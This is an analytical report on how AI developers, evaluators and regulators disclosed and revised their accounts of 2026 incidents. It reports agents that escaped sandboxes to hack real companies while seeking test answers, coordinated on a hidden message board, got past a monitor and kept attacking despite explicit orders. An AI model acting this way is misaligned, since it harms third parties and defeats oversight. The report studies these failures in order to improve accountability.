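# How AI safety institutions should communicate revisions and uncertainty during incidents

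## The institutions, their assessments and the kinds of trust at stake

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes harm, or acts outside its permitted limits in a way that could cause harm. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited recent examples of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) breaking out of test environments, entering government systems and getting round safeguards. Several bodies make public statements after an incident, and the first usually come out before anyone has worked out what happened. An assessment is an institution's stated judgement of what happened, how severe it was, why it happened or what may follow. A revision is any published change to an earlier assessment.

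Early assessments are often incomplete and sometimes wrong. The institution then has to decide when to say so and in what words, which may affect whether people act on the new assessment and whether they listen the next time. Public health agencies and weather services have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of the experimental evidence on how the public reacts comes from their fields. But weather services have the advantage of owning their instruments, while a body that assesses an AI incident usually has to ask for records from the company whose product caused it.

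### Who speaks, and what each can see

The developer holds most of the evidence. Its servers keep the logs of what the model did, and its staff know how they trained it and which safeguards were on. Where a customer runs an agent on its own machines, the customer holds part of the record. A developer can also act at once, by switching a model off or limiting who may use it, without waiting for an order. It answers to its owners and customers, and to courts and regulators where the law applies. Many developers also write and publish their own thresholds of dangerous capability that should trigger extra precautions. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that these thresholds differ substantially between companies and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

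Government evaluators test models, and sometimes investigate incidents, for the state. Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. A reorganisation that the Cabinet Office set out in July in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Because AISI is part of the government, people who distrust the government of the day have a reason to discount its statements.

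AISI has expertise but lacks the authority to match it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, which regained access only after 17 days. AISI also cannot require anyone to report an incident. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a letter published by UK Parliament asked the government what reporting requirements applied and whether it thought them adequate. In November the Commons committee listed ten gaps in British arrangements, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

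British ministers have moved some way on this. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 12 October he told Parliament that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would help it establish how AI cyber incidents occur. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are still to come, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

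What an evaluator can say during an incident also depends on how long its tests take. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute in October 2024, gives one to two weeks for the lightest, automated round of testing, including checks and reporting, and several weeks for the most thorough. Better tools may have shortened those times since, but reporters call on the first day. The paper also describes the science as too young for a test to certify a system as safe, and it does not claim that the institute's methods draw out everything a model can do. A test result is closer to a minimum estimate of the model's capability. In 2026 the AI Security Institute showed that raising the cap on the computing power an agent may use changes how capable it appears. Revisions will therefore tend to raise estimates of capability, even when the evaluator did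 nothing wrong the first time.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom's Hardware described the testing as voluntary and gave the Commerce Department's count of more than 40 completed assessments. CAISI cannot order a developer to do anything, but the Commerce Department can, because it administers American export controls.

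Independent evaluators are outside government. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do unaided and examines developers' claims about risk. It answers to its board and donors and has no legal powers. Its agreement with each developer determines what it can see and how much of that it can publish.

A regulator is a public authority that can issue orders or binding rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission the broadest written powers over general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations, require a developer to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as passed, these enforcement powers start in August 2026. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents.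 Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and much faster if lives are in imminent danger. Britain has no regulator dedicated to AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called in July for one that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release, as MLex reported in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

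An evaluator's first statement may thus rest on records that a developer selected, and a regulator's on a report that a developer wrote. An evaluator can also be the one that holds the records and has to explain the incident, as AISI was when agents took unauthorised actions during its own cyber tests in July 2026.

### What a revision can change

Suppose an AI agent working for a delivery company gets into other firms' computer systems. The institution assessing the incident might later have to change any of five things.

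| What changes | First statement | Revised statement |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and counts | "The agent entered three companies' systems." | "It entered five." |
| Severity | "Moderate: it read only delivery schedules." | "Serious: the files included patient records." |
| Explanation | "An engineer had left a password in its instructions." | "The agent guessed the password." |
| Forecast | "Other copies are unlikely to do this." | "Other copies will probably do this too." |
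| Advice | "Keep using the agent." | "Switch it off until the developer issues a fix." |

These can change separately. The count may rise from three to five while the severity stays the same. Advice may flip even though the facts of the incident haven't changed, because a fix has arrived or because the institution now thinks a shutdown costs too much. A new explanation shifts the blame, here from an engineer to the model and so to whoever trained it. A reversal is a change of advice, or of an order, to its opposite. It demands more of people than a new count does, since they may have to undo what the institution told them to do.

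The reason for a revision matters as much as its content. If investigators have read three of nine days of logs and announce "at least three companies so far", and the remaining logs show two more, the revision reports new evidence. The first statement was sound on the evidence available. If the first three days of logs already showed five companies and an analyst miscounted, the revision is a correction, because the earlier statement was wrong even on that evidence. In an intermediate case, an institution that has read a third of the logs announces "three companies in all". It counted properly but claimed more than it knew. This also calls for a correction, but institutions will be tempted to present it as an ordinary update.

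The right label can also depend on who is speaking. If the developer had all nine days of logs but gave the evaluator only three days' worth, the evaluator that repeats "three companies in all" in good faith may have been careless about its wording. The developer made the same announcement even though its own records contradicted it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is doubt about the fact or number itself, as in "between three and eight companies". Indirect uncertainty is doubt about the quality of the evidence behind a claim, as in "this count comes from logs the developer chose, which we have not checked against the originals".

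A statement can describe direct uncertainty precisely but convey indirect uncertainty poorly. For example, an evaluator with a tidy but incomplete set of logs could calculate a narrow range, report it honestly and still mislead readers, because the range covers only what the logs contain. Given how AI evaluators get their evidence, indirect uncertainty will often be the larger of the two, and widening the range by a fixed amount cannot account for it.

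Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. When a well-calibrated institution calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Nobody can judge calibration from a single statement. If a forecaster gives rain an 80% chance and the day stays dry, that day alone does not show that the forecaster made an error.

### Trust in what, and trust for what

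Trust in the claim is the belief that a statement is right. Trust in the source is the belief that whoever made it is competent and honest. People can hold one without the other. A householder who thinks the flood agency is incompetent may believe its warning because she can see the river, and someone who respects AISI may reasonably doubt its guess in the first hours of an incident. An honest statement of uncertainty should lower trust in the claim, at least among readers who would otherwise have taken the claim as settled. Experiments are needed to determine whether it also lowers trust in the source.

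Trust in the source consists of trust in its competence, the belief that it can get things right, and trust in its integrity, the belief that it will report what it finds without slanting it. A miscount damages trust in officials' competence, while evidence that they knew of the miscount for a month and kept quiet damages trust in their integrity. A reader may well consider a developer more technically competent than any government body and still not trust what it says about its own product.

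The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that institutions are wrong to aim for more trust, because trusting a fraud is a mistake that more trust makes worse. People need to trust the trustworthy and refuse trust to the rest, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can assess. They also need to judge trustworthiness for a given task. For example, it makes sense to rely on AISI's measurement of a model's hacking skill and to doubt its view of how hospitals should respond. Trust is warranted when it matches the source's reliability on the matter at hand.

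By this standard, an announcement fails if it leads people to trust an unreliable institution, however highly they rate it. Warranted trust is hard to measure, though, because a survey can show how much people trust an agency but not how much they should. Calibration partly shows how much trust an institution deserves if it makes many forecasts that anyone can check later, as weather services do every day. AI evaluators have far fewer incidents on which they can be judged, so their track record will remain limited for some time. Meanwhile, the public will have to rely on other signs, such as whether evaluators publish their methods and admit errors.

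### How experiments on wording work

Most of the evidence on how wording affects trust comes from experiments in which researchers write two or more versions of an announcement, real or invented, that differ in a single feature. For example, one version might give a number alone and another the same number with a range. The researchers recruit several hundred or several thousand people, often through an online survey panel, and randomly assign each person to read one version. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as "How much do you trust this agency?" on a scale from 1 to 7. Careful studies ask separately about trust in the claim and trust in its source, or about the source's competence and honesty. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in everything except what they read, so a difference in their average ratings larger than chance would produce must come from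 the wording.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers convert the difference into an effect size. The commonest is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. Suppose readers of a plain announcement rate the agency at 4.8 and readers of a version with a range rate it at 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. Then

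d = (4.8 − 4.5) / 1.5 = 0.2.

By the statistician Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A d of 0.2 is hard to see in individuals. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the plain version will be more trusting than a randomly chosen reader from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, a d of 0.2, researchers need about 390 people per version. A study with 100 per version that finds no difference therefore does not show that the wording is harmless. With 5,000 per version, even a d of 0.05, less than a tenth of a point on the scale in this example, will usually be statistically significant, but it is doubtful that any agency should rewrite its announcements for so small a difference.

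The basic design measures how much readers trust an agency, but not whether that trust is warranted. If giving a range lowers trust in an agency whose numbers are unreliable, the lower trust may be warranted. To find out, researchers would have to vary the agency's reliability as well as its wording, showing some readers an agency with a good record and others one with a bad record. The better wording would be the one that most increased readers' trust in the reliable agency relative to the unreliable one.

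## How the accounts of three AI incidents changed in 2026

Between 16 July and 4 August 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI agents had attacked real computer systems or people during tests of hacking skill. Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and OpenAI then admitted that its models had carried it out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that Claude had entered outside systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. AISI caught agents acting against strangers during its tests. The testers had all switched off the public versions' safeguards to see the most the models could do, and the agents were all trying to pass the test.

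Some of the early confusion came from the vocabulary. A model is the trained system, and an agent is one copy of it working on its own task, so a single model can run as thousands of agents at once. A run is one agent's attempt at a task. The transcript of a run records what the agent did and the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The first announcement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure "over a weekend" and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company said it had not finished checking whether the agents had touched customers' data. It did not know which model powered the agents and wrongly suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted model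 that anyone can download.

Five days later, in a post on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to "a combination of OpenAI models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model". The models were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well an AI system finds and uses flaws in software. They got out of their sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI called these findings preliminary.

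Hugging Face had left the model's identity open, so OpenAI's admission supplied that missing detail and corrected only the two guesses. In late November, the original notice still described the model as unknown and did not direct readers to OpenAI's post. Anyone who follows an old link to the notice will find an assessment that Hugging Face abandoned in July.

OpenAI's post left out a good deal. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls for fuller disclosure, including one from Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI added seven dated points to the top of the post on 28 July and two more on 29 July.

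One of those points concerned the "pre-release model", which OpenAI now called an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Most readers would take "pre-release" to mean that a release was coming, so this amounts to a correction, but OpenAI labelled it an update and left the original phrase in place further down. Another point was that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services. "Update" is a fair label for this addition, because OpenAI was still finding such cases as it worked through its records.

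Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 recorded actions. It published the reconstruction on 27 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach). Forlini noticed a change to the reconstruction on 29 July, and Dubach, a blogger who listed the revisions, dated another to 30 July. The edits changed the stated length of the attack, the account of another company's part in it, and the description of the datasets.

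The recovered actions run from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days. The agents spent roughly the first two days elsewhere and entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. The company shut them out on the Monday, so "over a weekend" had been roughly right for their time inside. Dubach writes that Hugging Face later reworded its reconstruction to distinguish the whole campaign from the two and a half days inside. The Washington Examiner, in *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, wrongly described the two and a half days of the attack as time an agent had spent in the company's system beforehand.

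On their way to Hugging Face, the agents had set up a base on a machine running on the cloud provider Modal. On 28 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quoted the reconstruction's description of this machine as a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure". By 3 August, when *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quoted the same passage, the description had changed to software "hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider".

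Those words shift the blame from Modal to one of its customers. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, had meanwhile told a reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the platform "was not compromised in any way" and that a customer had left an opening that anyone on the internet could use. Hugging Face's original sentence was accurate, since the machine was on Modal's infrastructure, but it could lead readers to conclude that the agents had hacked Modal. A company can lose business within two days over a conclusion like that.

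Hugging Face made a simpler correction to its account of the datasets. According to Dubach, it had at first used stronger language about answer keys. In the edited text, which Schneier quotes, Hugging Face wrote that the agents had opened five customer datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the test's challenges and solutions. The new wording includes no new finding about the files, so Hugging Face seems to have softened the claim because it had claimed more than it had checked.

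Forlini and Dubach differ on whether Hugging Face told readers about these edits. Forlini wrote that the company "quietly updated" its post on 29 July, while Dubach counts the changes as dated corrections and approves of them. Both could be right if Hugging Face changed the text on 29 July and added a dated note the next day.

The reported number of agents changed more than any other figure, although the low early numbers did not come from a count. Hugging Face's first notice referred to an "agent framework" acting through a swarm of sandboxes. Its reconstruction, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, opened with "an autonomous AI agent driven by a combination of OpenAI models". Journalists reinforced the impression of a single agent. Axios ran *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* on 21 July (2026), and Scientific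 American published *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. The Washington Examiner wrote of two agents because it took the two models OpenAI named to be two separate agents. OpenAI's own post referred to models in the plural and did not say how many agents there were.

On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. Its technical report, published the same day, said two models were involved in the intrusion. Two models and 700 agents are compatible, but a reader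 who had pictured a single program in July now had to picture hundreds of agents dividing up the work.

Both agent counts are approximate. The records OpenAI supplied were missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. There were also more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable.

METR and Redwood also changed the explanation. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had both written that the agents were after the test's solutions. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked. Many already had a way to produce the right final answer, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, includes this mistaken belief but still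 names the search for solutions online as a primary driver, so the two accounts differ in emphasis. Before publication, METR corrected and edited its text in response to feedback from OpenAI, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before its release.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, under terms that allowed OpenAI to redact non-public information. METR had thought a recurring word in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a joint project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. It recorded this minor misreading in a footnote.

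The revision that reflects worst on OpenAI concerns what the company knew and when. On 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date, so a reader could suppose that it had caught the agents during the attack. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had compromised an internal OpenAI service and caused an outage in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem and resumed the work. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds, from the same talk, that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

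The reports of 26 August added events going back to May. OpenAI disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI (2026) added in its technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and to the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The security team noticed suspicious activity again on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the activity to the intrusion.

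The sentence of 21 July was true, but it left out the facts that would have changed how people read it. OpenAI had the records of the May and June sightings all along, though the people who wrote the July post may not have connected them. OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the early July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board, and information does sometimes fail to reach the right people in large companies. The omission bears on the honesty of the people who wrote the post if they knew, and on the company's competence if they did not. Even a failure of competence would be serious, because everyone else depends on what the developer tells them.

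OpenAI was slightly inconsistent about how much it conceded. It admitted a failure in the summary, where it wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report of the same date, it wrote only that the same signals "could have" done so.

### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. On 9 September Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of the model Claude Opus 4.6.

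The scan missed the January incident because it did not include its transcripts. Anthropic had a very large number of records and wanted to publish quickly, so it used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. The agent overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation of the incidents.

Anthropic had held the January transcripts throughout, so the error in its July count came from its search. It treated the count as a mistake, explained what it had missed and why, and told the affected parties.

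Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before. These included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

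That is a much stronger basis than July's, though it does not rule out milder cases. It also depends on the first stage, because the second could not catch anything the first had missed. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test for a scan this large. Anthropic also has some reason to be wary of AI reviewers. One of its newer monitoring systems missed the most serious incident in a test, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

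Anthropic found the fourth incident in August and announced it on 9 September, at least nine days later. A company that needs to warn victims and check for further cases can defend a delay of that length, but this one is harder to judge because Anthropic has not given the exact date of the discovery.

Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the incidents were "closer to operational failures", meaning that the fault lay mostly in how the tests were set up. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, in which the model regularly described the internet as simulated.

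By September it no longer accepted that reasoning at face value. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the original transcripts and restarted the models from points partway through. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, signs that the target is real should make it stop. Clearer signs that the target was real made Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, more willing to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. When the researchers showed individual pieces of the evidence to fresh copies of the same model, without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

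Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, which Anthropic called "biased reasoning". An internal research model did stop when it realised that its surroundings were real, but it usually kept attacking when the researchers reran the episode. July's explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7 worst of all, because the model had recognised in its written reasoning that it was targeting a real company and had assumed without checking that this was allowed.

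The claim of "operational failures" became narrower. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned. That can be true even if the model's conduct was also at fault. The July wording had implied that the operational failures made fault in the model's conduct unlikely.

In the September text, Anthropic repeated the old claim, explained why it had made it, and then withdrew it. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It added that wanting to disclose promptly had constrained its early analysis, and gave much the same reason for the incomplete search.

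The need to publish quickly excuses flaws in the search more than it excuses the claim about belief, because going through 481 million transcripts takes time and affected companies benefit from early notice. Anthropic could have published "Claude wrote that it was in a simulation" instead of "Claude believed that it was in a simulation" on the same day and with the same evidence. The later experiments would not have undermined that wording, so Anthropic would have had less to retract.

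### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on the morning of 28 July and shut down the tests within about an hour. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) dates the institute's public disclosure to 4 August.

The figures in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) come from a single hacking exercise, which the institute ran 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond what the test allowed and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a piece of public software and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

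AISI warned readers not to count the 19 actions as 19 incidents, since most belonged to one long effort by one agent. A similar caution applies to ranking the three cases by their headline numbers, which count different units. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven runs, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four of the runs. Hugging Face listed about 17,600 actions in what is commonly called one incident.

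The August report described AISI's own part in some detail. The institute had deliberately left the internet open, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so that agents believed no permitted solution existed. The report also listed what AISI did not yet know. A few events under unusual conditions could not show how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. AISI also could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and its analysis so far gave "a mixed picture".

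AISI's caution looks better beside Anthropic's statement of five days earlier. Both institutions were trying to explain why Mythos 5 had attacked real targets in separate tests, and both had transcripts in which the model called real things simulated. Anthropic reported that the model believed the targets were simulated, while AISI reported that it could not tell whether the model believed this. When further work undermined the idea of an innocent misunderstanding, Anthropic had a claim to withdraw, but AISI only had to answer a question it had left open.

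On 28 September, according to its list of posts, AISI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. On 1 October it described changes to its test security and the work still to do. On 23 October it published its study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before the agent submitted its harmful code. They condensed the record up to that point into a summary, as the testing system does when a record grows too long for the model. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the person in charge of the software was real and had nothing to do with the test. They let the model continue from there in a simulation with no internet access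 and, separately, asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and exceed its task.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 insertions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 samples. It also defended itself with poor arguments. For example, it often inferred that the person in charge was an AI because the software included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants.

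Järviniemi and colleagues see this as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", their name for roughly what Anthropic had called biased reasoning. They do not claim to know what the agent understood in July, which was the question in August, and replaying edited versions of the episode cannot settle it. But the replays show that the answer matters less than it seemed to. If the model attacks just as often when it can correctly state that the victim is real, a mistaken belief probably did not drive its behavior. Other models had the same gap between what they said and what they did, though for some of them, whether the gap appeared depended on the exact question the researchers asked.

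In August AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", and that some of the actions had had a limited effect in contained circumstances. The summary of the October study by Järviniemi and colleagues includes the phrase "no real-world consequences or harm caused", but this refers to their own follow-up experiments, all of which took place in simulation. Out of context, the phrase could be mistaken for a revision of AISI's finding from no evidence of harm to no harm. The more limited August finding is the one to quote for the July incident.

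### How long each claim stood

None of these reports measures how the revisions affected trust. Some writers responded favourably. *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, praised AISI's 35-page technical report as "admirably thorough", for instance, and Dubach defended Hugging Face's edits. But two favourable writers don't show how the public reacted, and no randomly chosen group read a version of events without the revisions. Readers can still use the dates and wording to compare how long each claim stood and how openly it was replaced.

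| First claim | Revised claim | Days between | Did anyone flag the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July: model unknown | OpenAI, 21 July: OpenAI's models | 5 | OpenAI announced it; Hugging Face's notice stayed as it was |
| Hugging Face, 27 July: agents used a sandbox on a provider's infrastructure | Hugging Face, 29–30 July: a customer ran it, and the provider was not compromised | 2–3 | Disputed: "quietly updated" for Forlini, a dated correction for Dubach |
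| Hugging Face, 27 July: stronger wording about answer keys | Hugging Face, 30 July: names and files "suggest a connection" to the test | 3 | Yes, according to Dubach |
| OpenAI, 21 July: a "pre-release model" | OpenAI, 28 July: a prototype never meant for release | 7 | Dated, but as an update; the old phrase remained |
| Hugging Face, 27 July: "an autonomous AI agent" | METR, 26 August: about 700 agents in the attack | 30 | Presented as a new finding |
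| OpenAI, 21 July: activity discovered internally, no date given | OpenAI, 26 August: detected on 19 July, after earlier signs in May and June | 36 | OpenAI acknowledged the missed signs in new reports |
| Anthropic, 30 July: three incidents | Anthropic, 9 September: four | 41 | Yes, with the reason for the omission |
| Anthropic, 30 July: "closer to operational failures" | Anthropic, 9 September: biased reasoning and recklessness | 41 | Yes; it repeated the old claim and withdrew it |
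| AISI, 4 August: uncertain what the agent understood | Järviniemi and colleagues, 23 October: evidence supports motivated reasoning | 80 | Yes; AISI had listed the question as open |

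## Setting the rules for publication before an incident

Anthropic said that two weaknesses in its July disclosure were partly due to its wish to publish promptly. Every institution that reports on an incident gives up some accuracy for speed. It can set a rule for how much accuracy to give up before an incident happens, when nobody yet knows which company or minister a quick statement would embarrass. Outsiders can then check whether it followed that rule.

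The rule should first settle who speaks about what. The developer is best placed to describe what its logs contain, an evaluator to describe what a model can do, and a regulator to tell users how to respond. Each needs a named person who can publish without clearance from the company under investigation. Whoever publishes a claim should also have to keep it current. Hugging Face's first notice still described the attacking model as unknown four months after OpenAI had identified it. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had to add one line and a link.

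The institution can also match its wording to its evidence. It can write "the company reports" when it has only the company's statement, and should save "we have confirmed" for when the evaluator has checked the original logs. Explaining why a model acted as it did requires experiments, which Anthropic had not yet run when it described Claude's beliefs in July.

Institutions should publish updates at fixed times, even when they have nothing new to report. If they publish only when they have news, readers can't tell whether an investigation is continuing or has stalled. A timetable also makes it harder to hold back an awkward finding until a busier news day.

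### What the law requires, and how soon

Several laws now set deadlines for developers to report incidents to governments, but the reports mostly aren't made public. California's SB 53 requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone could die imminently, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

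New York will be stricter. Its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, following amendments that the governor signed in March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't gain time by delaying its determination. Illinois also has a law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

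The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), but it sets no deadline in days for these models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, sets the companies that signed it a separate deadline for each type of harm and requires regular updates until the incident is over. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

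A different duty covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, which the Act calls high-risk. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and a serious incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at most. It is unclear whether this duty binds anyone yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not postpone Article 73. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, it brought the reporting duty forward to 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*. A company could still argue that it has no duty to report because no system is legally high-risk until the classification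 rules apply.

| Rule | In force in December 2026? | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | "Without undue delay" | No timetable in the Act |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that signed | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution |
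| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Formally, but perhaps binding nobody yet | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | An incomplete first report may precede a complete one |
| California SB 53 | Yes | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Developer may amend |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Developer may amend |

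With deadlines this short, first reports will regularly need revision. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. If all these deadlines had applied and run from that day, the first report would have been due on 23 July in New York, on 25 July under the code and on 4 August in California. The estimate of 700 agents, the new explanation of what they were seeking and OpenAI's account of the warning signs in May and June all came out on 26 August, after even the code's first four-weekly update would have been due. Of nine early claims about the summer's incidents that later findings replaced or settled, five had stood for 30 days or more.

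A report that seemed on time can turn out to be late if a revised timeline moves the date from which the deadline is counted. OpenAI's August reports revealed that in late May staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, so a regulator could ask whether the company should have been counting from then.

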